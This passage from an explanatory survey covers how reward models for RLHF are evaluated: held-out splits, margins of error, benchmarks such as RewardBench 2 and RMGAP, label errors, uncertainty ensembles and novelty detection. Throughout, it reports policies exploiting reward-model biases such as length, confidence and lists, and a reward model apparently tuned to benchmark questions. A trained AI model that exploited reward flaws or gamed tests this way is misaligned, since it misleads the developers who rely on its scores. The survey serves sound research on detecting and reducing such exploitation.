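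Fein and colleagues couldn't use the method to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. The cooking company would have the same problem if fine-tuning had merged warnings and length, because removing the effect of length would also remove the value of warnings. *HARVE* (2026) removes several directions from the scoring head at once, using matched pairs of good and exploitative responses, and reports better resistance to exploitation in eight reward models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead trains the model to separate the features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't.

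### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias from a reward model can make a policy exploit another bias more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls this bias substitution, and a small calculation shows how it arises.

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a weight of 1 to length and 1 to confidence, each measured in standard deviations. Hedges take up words, so in the starting policy's responses the two have a correlation of −0.5. If both follow bell curves and the penalty for drifting from the starting policy has strength 1, optimisation moves the average of each feature by its own weight plus the correlation times the other's weight:

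| Starting policy | Reward model | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation −0.5 | Original | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correlation −0.5 | Length removed | −0.5 | +1 |
| Correlation 0 | Original | +1 | +1 |
| Correlation 0 | Length removed | 0 | +1 |

Removing the preference for length doubles the rise in confidence for the policy with correlated features. The weight on confidence hasn't changed, but the preference for length had been limiting that rise. For the other policy, the correction works as intended.

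The reward model and the correction are the same in both cases, so any score on a fixed set of responses is the same too. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies and show that the same correction succeeds for one, succeeds with a side effect for another, replaces one bias with another for the third, and overcorrects for the fourth. All four cases give identical results on the fixed test set, even for a tester who knows each response's true reward.

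They also produced a substitution in real training by optimising a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty on length. At the highest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. It's less clear that overconfidence explains the lost accuracy, since forcing answers to be shorter may have reduced it directly. The experiment used only one policy and one reward model, so other pairings could behave differently.

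Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five lowered the true reward, or the researchers' proxy for it, in at least one setting. These include the method from *One Bias After Another*, a paper led by two of the same researchers, although the method helped with four of the five reward models in the new test. Another correction cut the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04, but within individual prompts, all four of the strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction.

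Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the responses it leads a policy to produce, using at least two policies from different families. The cooking company could have each policy write 30 answers to each of a few hundred medical prompts, then select the best answer to each prompt with the original reward model and again with the corrected one. It would compare the two sets for length, confidence and agreement with the user, and pay a pharmacist to check a sample for errors. The pharmacist should also note any other differences between the sets, because the correction could have increased a bias that nobody measured.

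## Testing accuracy on prompts kept out of training

A reward model can pass all the tests that need no labels and still give the wrong answers higher scores. To measure how often its scores match people's preferences on medical questions, the cooking company has to pay people to compare medical answers and keep those questions out of training.

### Splitting by prompt, topic and source

The company can hold comparisons out in three ways, each a harder test than the last.

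| Split | What stays out of training | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| By prompt | A random sample of prompts, with all their responses | Performance on new questions of a familiar kind |
| By topic | Every prompt on one subject, such as painkillers | Performance on a subject that nobody compared |
| By source | Every comparison from another app, group of raters or set of language models | Performance when several things change together |

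Suppose the model gets 80% of comparisons right on the first split, 76% on the second and 65% on the third. Its accuracy drops about four points when the subject is new. The further drop of eleven points on the third split could come from the new source's questions, response writers or raters. The company can separate these effects by changing one at a time, for example by having its usual raters judge the new source's answers.

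Accuracy on a single held-out topic may not be typical of new topics. Painkillers, for example, may resemble something in the training data. It is better to repeat the test with several topics, retraining the reward model each time, and look at the spread in accuracy as well as the average.

Near-duplicate prompts undermine all three splits. "How do I reheat chicken?" and "best way to warm up cooked chicken" are different strings, and a random split will often put one in training and the other in the test. If 30% of the test prompts have a near-duplicate in training, and the model gets 90% right on those and 70% on the rest, the measured accuracy is 76%, six points above its accuracy on new questions.

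Grouping similar prompts before splitting them, and keeping each group on one side of the split, keeps near-copies of training prompts out of the test set. *RMGAP* removed exact copies, then used embeddings to find prompts with similar meanings and kept one from each cluster. Public data also need checking against their sources. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al.) compared its prompts with twenty widely used language model tests and made sure that none overlapped.

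A test set also becomes less reliable as developers use it to make decisions. If a company tests twenty equally good reward models on 400 comparisons and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will overstate the model's accuracy by up to about four points on average, through luck alone. The company therefore needs one set of prompts for choosing a model and another, used only once, for measuring the chosen model's accuracy.

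### How many comparisons to label

With n independent comparisons and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a reward model's accuracy is 75% on 400 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is 4.2 percentage points either way. A test needs about 530 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This assumes that the original 80% is exact. If it is also a test result, each of the two tests needs about 1,100 comparisons.

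Several comparisons on one prompt are worth less than the same number on separate prompts, because the model tends to get them right or wrong together. With K comparisons per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the effective number is

n / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If the company labels ten pairs on each of 40 prompts and the correlation ρ is 0.2, its 400 comparisons are equivalent to about 143 independent ones (400/2.8). The margin of error grows from 4 points to 7. A simple way to get valid error bars without estimating ρ is to resample whole prompts at random, with replacement, and measure how much the accuracy varies.

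Testing two reward models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise. Suppose they choose differently on 60 of 400 pairs, and the first is right on 36 of those and the second on 24. On the other 340 pairs, the models are either both right or both wrong, so those pairs don't affect the difference in accuracy. The first model is ahead by 12/400, or 3 points, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Testing each model on a separate set of 400 pairs would give a margin of about 6 points.

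The same arithmetic applies to leaderboard scores. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, but only 160 of them test precise instructions. At 40% accuracy, the margin of error for that category is 7.6 points, so a lead of 2.5 points, or four prompts, could be due to chance.

### Early experiments on unfamiliar prompts

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested whether unfamiliar prompts or unfamiliar responses do more harm. They used a small public reward model and the comparisons between summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected in 2020, where the prompt is the text to be summarised. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results.

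| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The predictions were sorted into ten bins by the model's confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. A bin where the model averages 80% confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 10 points.

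Translating the summaries reduced accuracy over three times as much as translating the prompts did, and it made the model overconfident. LeVine and colleagues then replaced, inserted or deleted words at random to control how far the text differed from the training data. With moderately garbled summaries, which still looked fairly normal, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration worsened. With heavily garbled ones, confidence fell enough that calibration was better than on the original text.

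The small loss of accuracy on unfamiliar prompts is only weak evidence that this model generalizes well to them. Even when the prompts consisted entirely of random words, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model's scores depended little on the prompt.

They also tried to detect unfamiliar comparisons from the two scores alone, using a quantity called the energy score:

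E = −log(exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

Low rewards give a high E, which the method treats as a sign of unfamiliar text. Given one translated and one original comparison, it correctly identified the translated one 73% of the time when only the summaries were translated, 63% when only the prompts were, and 77% when both were. Guessing would give 50%. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the method misclassified 60% to 72% of the other, which is too many for most uses.

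The method's basis is also weak, because E depends partly on each prompt's arbitrary zero point. Adding 5 to both scores lowers E by 5.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, covered far more kinds of change between training and test data. They built 69 pairs of datasets, trained a reward model on the first of each pair and tested it on the second. In one pair, the model trains on cooking and is tested on mathematics. To separate poor generalisation from inability to do the task, they divided the model's accuracy on the second dataset by the accuracy it could reach when trained on that dataset.

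Reward models often did well on kinds of prompts they hadn't been trained on. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained to judge answers to Python programming problems, got 84% right on questions about US history, which was 87% of the accuracy it could have reached. But models did much worse on pairs of replies designed to catch particular mistakes. In one pair, the prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids a reply in capitals, then mentions that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the reply in capitals.

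Clymer and colleagues compared their trained reward model with a baseline that needs no comparisons and chooses the response to which the original language model assigns a higher probability. The reward model's choices matched the baseline's on 70% of the test examples and the correct labels on only 66%. They doubted that the model was learning to favour probable text, because models trained where the baseline worked well weren't much more likely to make the same mistakes as the baseline. Training may instead pick up whatever features were prominent in the original text, such as a helpful or agreeable tone.

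Two easy baselines are to pick the response with the higher probability under a language model and to pick the longer response. If a reward model trained on cooking comparisons gets 78% of medical comparisons right, and picking the more probable response gets 76% right, the cooking comparisons have contributed very little.

On a harder selection of 15 pairs, accuracy on familiar data poorly predicted accuracy on new data. Standard fine-tuning averaged 94% on data like its training data, while a method that only finds a direction in the language model's existing features averaged 86%. On the new data, standard fine-tuning improved on the probability baseline by 4% of the attainable accuracy, and the second method improved on it by 12%. The second method still did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six of the 15 pairs.

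Larger models generalised better across large changes of subject, but not on the pairs designed to catch mistakes. Across all 69 pairs, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.90 with that of the 30-billion one, so a company can use a small model to find out which topics a larger one will have trouble with. These language models are old, and ChatGPT wrote many of the test responses, so the exact accuracies matter less than the difference between the two kinds of test.

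### Tests built from new prompts

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 because most tests of reward models recycled prompts that developers had already seen. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from chatbot users. In five of its six categories, the model scores a point only if it ranks one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth category has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the model doesn't strongly prefer one right answer to another.

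Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. This is partly because each prompt has more wrong responses. Developers may also have tuned their models to the old test, since scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves.

RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether a response is correct, on topic or safe. Its labels are therefore easier to defend, but a good score is weak evidence that a reward model can predict whether patients want one warning or two. Because anyone can now download the prompts, they will not stay out of later models' training data.

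*RMGAP* tests whether a model can follow a change in what the user wants. The four responses in each of its 1,097 sets vary in how formal, brief, technical, objective and structured they are, and each response has its own prompt. For a question on armed robbery, for example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt has three wordings.

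The best of 24 models, Qwen3-235B, put the intended response first 49.27% of the time. It is a large general-purpose language model and ranked all four responses at once. The best model with a scoring head, the much smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 49.16%. A model that ignores the prompt would get exactly 25%.

Both models got about 70% of pairwise comparisons right. The three comparisons behind each choice all involve the same intended response, so they aren't independent. If they were, the models would choose the intended response only 34% of the time (0.7³). This dependence is one reason ten pairs from one prompt provide less information than ten pairs from ten prompts. It also means a company that will use best-of-N sampling should measure best-of-N accuracy directly instead of calculating it from pairwise accuracy.

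The two models nearly tie, but the scoring-head model is much more reliable. It ranked all four responses in the same order across the three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the large language model. The prompts and responses in *RMGAP* are synthetic, however, and people's own prompts may be less explicit about their preferences.

### Labelling only the disagreements

If pairs on which two reward models agree can't separate them, it makes sense to label only the others. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, turned this into a tournament among ten reward models:

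1. Draw 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, rewritten to make them less familiar, and have five language models from a pool of 20 answer each one.
2. Score every response with every reward model. Rescale each model's scores so that its lowest on the whole dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.
3. For each two reward models, compute the difference between their margins on every pair of responses. If one gives response A a margin of +0.6 and the other gives it −0.3, the difference is 0.9.
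4. Keep the ten pairs with the largest differences. Ten reward models make 45 match-ups, so this leaves 450 pairs to label.
5. Ask a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, which response is better. A reward model wins a point if it agrees with the judge and its opponent doesn't.
6. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to these wins to get an overall ranking.

Labelling every pair would have taken 10,000 judgements. The ranking barely changed across five runs with different prompts and language models, but choosing the 450 pairs at random gave unstable rankings.

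The results clash with RewardBench 2. The table shows seven of the ten models, with their pairwise accuracy on *RMGAP* where available.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | *RMGAP* | Agreement with the judge on contested pairs | Rank in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | – | 91.6% | 1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | – | 74.8% | 2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 67.3% | 49.9% | 4 |
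| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 64.7% | 44.1% | 6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 70.0% | 37.6% | 7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | – | 26.0% | 9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 68.0% | 24.9% | 10 |

The model with the highest score on RewardBench 2 came last. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overstate how well it handles new cases. But *RMGAP* also uses newly written prompts, and the two newer Skywork models in its table beat the two older models, as they do on RewardBench 2. New prompts alone therefore don't explain the reversal.

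The judge may explain part of this result. Luo and colleagues give examples of some reward models choosing short answers where the judge chose more detailed ones. A Skywork model, for instance, chose the shorter response to a question about what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff, while the judge chose the more comprehensive one. Several newer reward models favour brevity, so the tournament may partly rank models by how closely they match the judge's preference for detail. However, three language-processing researchers labelled 200 of the contested pairs and agreed with the judge on 94.5% of them. This is strong support for the judge, although the researchers' preferences may differ from those of ordinary users.

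A bigger limit is that contested pairs are rare by design. Suppose two reward models disagree on 10% of ordinary pairs and the first is right on 80% of those. The first is much more accurate on the contested pairs, but only 6 points more accurate overall. Similarly, the model that scored 24.9% in the table could still get most ordinary comparisons right, since the method selects the pairs on which it differs most from the other models.

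The rescaling in step 2 can also affect which pairs the method selects. A reward model whose scores vary a lot between prompts has a wide range, so its rescaled margins within a prompt shrink. Its match-ups will then mostly use pairs where the other model's margin is extreme. Some selected pairs are also wasted, because two models' margins can differ greatly, such as 0.9 and 0.1, while favouring the same response.

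The cooking company could use the method to choose between two finalists, labelling about 50 contested medical pairs with a pharmacist. It would still need a random sample to learn how accurate the winner is.

### When the labels are wrong

Errors in the labels put a ceiling on measured accuracy. If a share e of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, a model with true accuracy a appears to have

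a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 5% of labels wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and a perfect one scores 95%.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, another test of reward models. Land had helped to build RewardBench 2. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions and fitted the exam boards' model with two extra parameters:

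P(model m matches the label on item i) = c_i + (d_i − c_i) / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ_m − b_i)))

Here c_i is the chance that a model with very little ability matches the label, and d_i is the chance that a model with unlimited ability does. On a sound question d_i is near 1, even if the question is hard. On a mislabelled question, stronger models match the label less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with d_i fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if the fit with d_i at 0 was better.

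Of the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% were either mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. These shares imply that 6% or 7% of the fitted questions have one of these faults. The language model GPT-5.4 judged which labels were wrong, with help from other strong models, so the estimates may miss errors that all of these models share.

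Many of the errors came from the rule that produced the label. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a terse correct response with a detailed one that contains a planted mistake, but sometimes the detailed response is still better. Other benchmarks contain errors copied from older ones. In one pair, the answer labelled as better says that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

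The faulty labels helped catch suspicious scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which came first on RewardBench 2 and last in the tournament, agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had flagged as wrong, against 38% for other reward models. Either its large training set included similar examples or its developers had tuned it to benchmarks of this kind. The wrong labels can't account for much of its lead. If 5% of labels were wrong, agreeing with another 40% of them would add 2 percentage points to its score. But a model that has seen the test questions would also gain on the correctly labelled ones.

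A company without answers from 114 models can rank questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the label. When Land and Bikel did this, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled. An expert should recheck the most disputed pairs without seeing the original label, along with a random sample of the rest, because correcting only the labels that models dispute would raise every model's accuracy.

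### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Test accuracy matters mainly because it helps predict how well a reward model will work when it is used to select responses or train a language model. It predicts performance in best-of-N sampling fairly well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select from 16 responses to each question in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

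In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models after flipping different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the ground truth for evaluating the other nine. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Models with nearly the same accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

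The choice of test prompts affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. For best-of-N sampling on mathematics, accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, while accuracy in the four other categories had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. In reinforcement learning, testing on the same category didn't consistently improve the forecast. Wen and colleagues also found that, for a fixed labelling budget, more responses per prompt gave better forecasts. This conflicts with the earlier advice to spread comparisons over many prompts, which gives the most precise estimate of pairwise accuracy. For a builder who cares most about best-of-N sampling, it is worth using fewer prompts to get four or more responses to each.

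The results of reinforcement learning are harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, a version of Tulu 3 that scored 54.1 on a set of standard tasks before this training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Three weak ones | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Nine decent ones built on Tulu 3, trained on prompts like the policy's | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
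| Two built on Tulu 3, trained on other prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Weak reward models produced weak policies, but scores above about 50 brought no further gain. The three highest-scoring models were also the three best at choosing from 16 responses, yet they barely improved the policy, apparently because they were built on a different language model from it. The two models trained on other prompts lost one to four points relative to the nine above them. Their training data also had different responses and labels, so we can't attribute the whole loss to the prompts.

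Several other results show a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and how well it works in use. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models gave better policies than the most accurate ones, in experiments with small reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score does not always give a better policy. It also found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of preferences that differ between people, had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. Two older tests of the same kind had lower correlations.

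*R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of generative reward models and the performance of the policies trained with them. On one of its benchmarks, all the models scored between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that a weak correlation was almost inevitable. A score that also considered the models' reasons for their judgments had a correlation of 0.95 on the same benchmark. These findings are consistent with those of Malik and colleagues if accuracy can be used to distinguish poor reward models from decent ones but not to rank the decent ones.

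Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margins. A reward model that orders every pair correctly by a margin of 0.01 has perfect accuracy but gives the optimiser almost no signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the spread of a model's scores across a policy's responses to a prompt matters as well as its accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the labels on a growing share of training comparisons. The average margin halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for another, but accuracy did not fall in proportion. With half the labels swapped, which makes them pure noise, a model's scores still tended to rise with response length.

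Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which mistakes matter in a simplified model of reinforcement learning with a single prompt. A wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes that response. A wrong score below the policy's current average reward is usually harmless too, unless the response is one of the best. Some mistakes help. Suppose the policy often writes a mediocre answer on ibuprofen and rarely an excellent one. With perfectly accurate rewards, training can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time, while a reward model that underrates that answer speeds up progress.

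Shang and colleagues weighted each error by the harm they expected it to do. Across three families of language models, this weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. The weights depend on the policy, so the same reward model can have a different weighted accuracy for each policy it is used to train.

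For the cooking company, the most direct test is a small trial of the intended use. The company could reuse the set-up suggested for testing a correction, with 30 answers to each of 200 held-out medical prompts. Pharmacists and patients would compare the reward model's pick for each prompt with an answer drawn at random from the other 29. If the pick wins 65% of the time, the margin of error is 6.6 points, so the trial would show that the reward model picks answers better than chance. If the company goes on to reinforcement learning, it should repeat the trial on the trained policy's answers.

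## Estimating uncertainty on a new prompt and acting on it

Suppose the cooking company's reward model orders 80% of held-out medical pairs correctly. That figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the model orders a particular pair of answers about ibuprofen correctly. To judge that pair, the company needs a warning signal that it can compute from the prompt and responses without a label. The two scores alone are a poor signal, as LeVine and colleagues found with their energy score. Better signals measure how much the scores vary among reward models that fit the comparisons equally well, or how unusual the responses are.

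### Too little data or divided raters

More comparisons reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which here means disagreement among raters. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds.

Imagine listing every reward model that fits the comparisons about equally well. Each gives some probability p that a rater will prefer response A. If we count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the variance of one rater's choice splits into two parts, as *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty methods for reward models, sets out:

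variance of the choice = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first part is disagreement among raters, and the second is lack of data.

| Predictions of the models that fit | Average prediction | Disagreement among raters | Lack of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half give 90%, half give 10% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| All give 73% | 73% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Half give 96%, half give 50% | 73% | 0.14 | 0.05 |

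The first two pairs both get a margin of about 0, so the margin alone can't show whether raters were divided or data were missing. Some methods still treat a small margin as a sign of uncertainty. They also miss the uncertainty in the last row, where the margin is well above 0 although the data are thin.

Other methods train a reward model to output a variance along with each score. *RewardUQ* classifies this variance as an estimate of noise in the judgements. The variance is itself a prediction, so it can be unjustifiably small on an unfamiliar response.

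### Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian heads

Nobody can list every model that fits, so the practical methods sample or approximate them. *RewardUQ* compares four:

| Method | How it gets several scores for a response | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Separate small networks read the same frozen features | 20 heads |
| Ensemble of adapters | Each member has its own small set of added weights throughout the language model, so the features differ too | 8 adapters |
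| Dropout | Each pass switches off a random selection of features before the last layer of a DPO model | 20 passes |
| Bayesian linear head | A formula gives the spread directly | One head |

The first three methods use the average as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. The Bayesian head uses the variance formula from the section on coverage, without the p(1 − p) weights.

The heads in an ensemble are trained on the same features and comparisons but start from different random weights. This can be enough to make them disagree where the data contain no evidence. Suppose that in the cooking data, one more warning always comes with a hundred more words. Every training step then changes the weights on warnings and length (in hundreds of words) by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays fixed. A head that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.2 keeps a difference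 of 0.5, and one that starts with −0.4 and 0.1 keeps a difference of −0.5. For a new pair in which one answer has one more warning and a hundred fewer words, the two heads give margins of 0.5 and −0.5. This disagreement correctly signals that the data contain no evidence about such pairs. If both heads had started with weights of 0, both would give a margin of 0 and so agree despite the lack of evidence.

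For this reason, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head close to its own starting weights. How much the heads disagree then depends partly on how widely the builder spreads those starting weights, just as the Bayesian variance depends on the ridge term.

Ensembles also need protection from the prompt offset, the constant that same-prompt comparisons can't detect. Suppose three members score two answers like this:

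| | Answer A | Answer B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 3 | −3 | −4 | 1 |

The scores for answer A have a standard deviation of 4, even though all three members give the same margin. Taking the lowest score for each answer would use only member 3's scores, because its zero point is lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls each pair's scores towards an average of zero. To compare two responses, it is simpler to compute each member's margin and then take the standard deviation of the margins.

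### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* tuned the methods on UltraFeedback, trained them on UltraFeedback and two other preference datasets, and tested them on RewardBench. The training sets had about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models built from Qwen3 that had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons.

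Each method gives every response an interval around its score. The study calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Suppose a method produces these results on 1,000 pairs:

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Order right | 500 | 300 |
| Order wrong | 40 | 160 |

The model is confident and wrong on 40 of 1,000 pairs, or 4%. It is right on 93% of the confident pairs and 65% of the others, so the warning is useful. A method could cut the confident-and-wrong rate to 0% by making every interval very wide, so the study's ranking score also gives credit for predictions that are confident and right.

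The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The base model mattered more than the method. The two methods that use frozen features did much better with features from a Skywork reward model. With features from a general-purpose model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also train the language model. Gains shrank as models got larger, because confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose.

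The Skywork models' advantage may be partly specific to benchmarks, given Land and Bikel's evidence that a related model may have trained on similar questions.

Most methods were reasonably well calibrated. Predicted preference rates were typically within 10 percentage points of the actual rates, and the bounds were typically off by less than 4 points. But the measure for bounds counts an error only when the actual rate falls outside them, so very wide bounds score almost perfectly. An ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had much worse bounds than ensembles on the smaller versions.

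The intervals make some pairs look less certain than they are. An error shared by both responses' scores cancels in the margin but still widens both intervals, which can make them overlap. For the Bayesian head, the study also uses each response's own features instead of the difference between them, which can overstate the uncertainty further.

*RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so its results show which methods flag errors on fixed responses, but not which would still do so once training pushes a policy toward high-scoring responses.

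### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues trained both reward models and policies. For the reward models, they pretrained T5, a small language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out comparisons from the training source, the accuracy of these models varied by about one percentage point or less, but two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half of the time.

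Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same responses, so an ensemble of five worked better when each member was pretrained separately. In a test with the largest models on summaries of Reddit posts, the response picked by a single reward model beat the starting policy's response 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

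Even separate pretraining did not prevent errors that all the members made:

- **Lists.** When the researchers trained an assistant against the ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the comparisons it was about 8%, among both preferred and rejected answers.
- **Length.** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- **Missing numbers.** Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed many of the figures from them.

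Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles represent uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate the same trend. They expect dropout to have the same problem, since neither method measures how far a response is from the training data.

A short calculation shows how shared errors hide themselves. Suppose each of five members has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and that any two members' errors have the same correlation:

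| Correlation between errors | Typical disagreement among members | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

As ensemble members share more of their errors, their average becomes less accurate and their disagreement becomes a weaker warning of error. Adding members doesn't solve this, because with an error correlation of 0.6, even an infinite ensemble would have a typical error 0.77 times that of a single member.

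Later theory supports this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that growing an ensemble leads to the policy that maximizes the members' average reward. If the members share no bias, that average approaches the true reward and the ensemble reduces exploitation, but any shared bias stays in the average and the policy optimizes for it. The paper notes that developers often build all the members from one base model, which makes shared errors likely.

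### Detecting unfamiliar responses

Novelty detection looks for responses unlike those in the training data, such as a summary twice as long, whether or not the members of an ensemble disagree about them. The simplest version averages the features of the training responses and measures how far a new response is from that average. But a response can be close to the average and still be unlike any training response. If half of the training responses have 50 words and half have 500, a response of 275 words is exactly average in length, even though no training response was close to that length. Measuring the distance to the nearest few training responses instead avoids this mistake.

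Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use prediction error instead. Their method works like this:

1. Take the output of an intermediate layer of the reward model, which stays frozen.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict that output from the prompt and response. The training text is a set of typical responses from the policy, and it needs no labels.
3. Run both networks on each new response. The squared difference between the prediction and the real output is the novelty score. It tends to be small for text like the training text and large for other text.
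4. Put the reward and the novelty score on the same scale, subtract a multiple of the novelty score from the reward, and pick the response with the highest result.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote up to 512 responses to each question. The second network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the share of correct answers at the best number of responses, then at 512.

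| Test | Reward alone | Novelty penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, other reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

With the reward alone, accuracy fell as the number of responses grew, because there were more responses that the reward model overrated. The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the penalty worked best without the reward model, which evidently reduced accuracy there.

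Accuracy on GSM8K at 512 responses was 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's features, but at most 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network. Larger second networks predicted the features more accurately but were worse at picking responses, because a network that predicts everything well makes no large errors to use as a warning.

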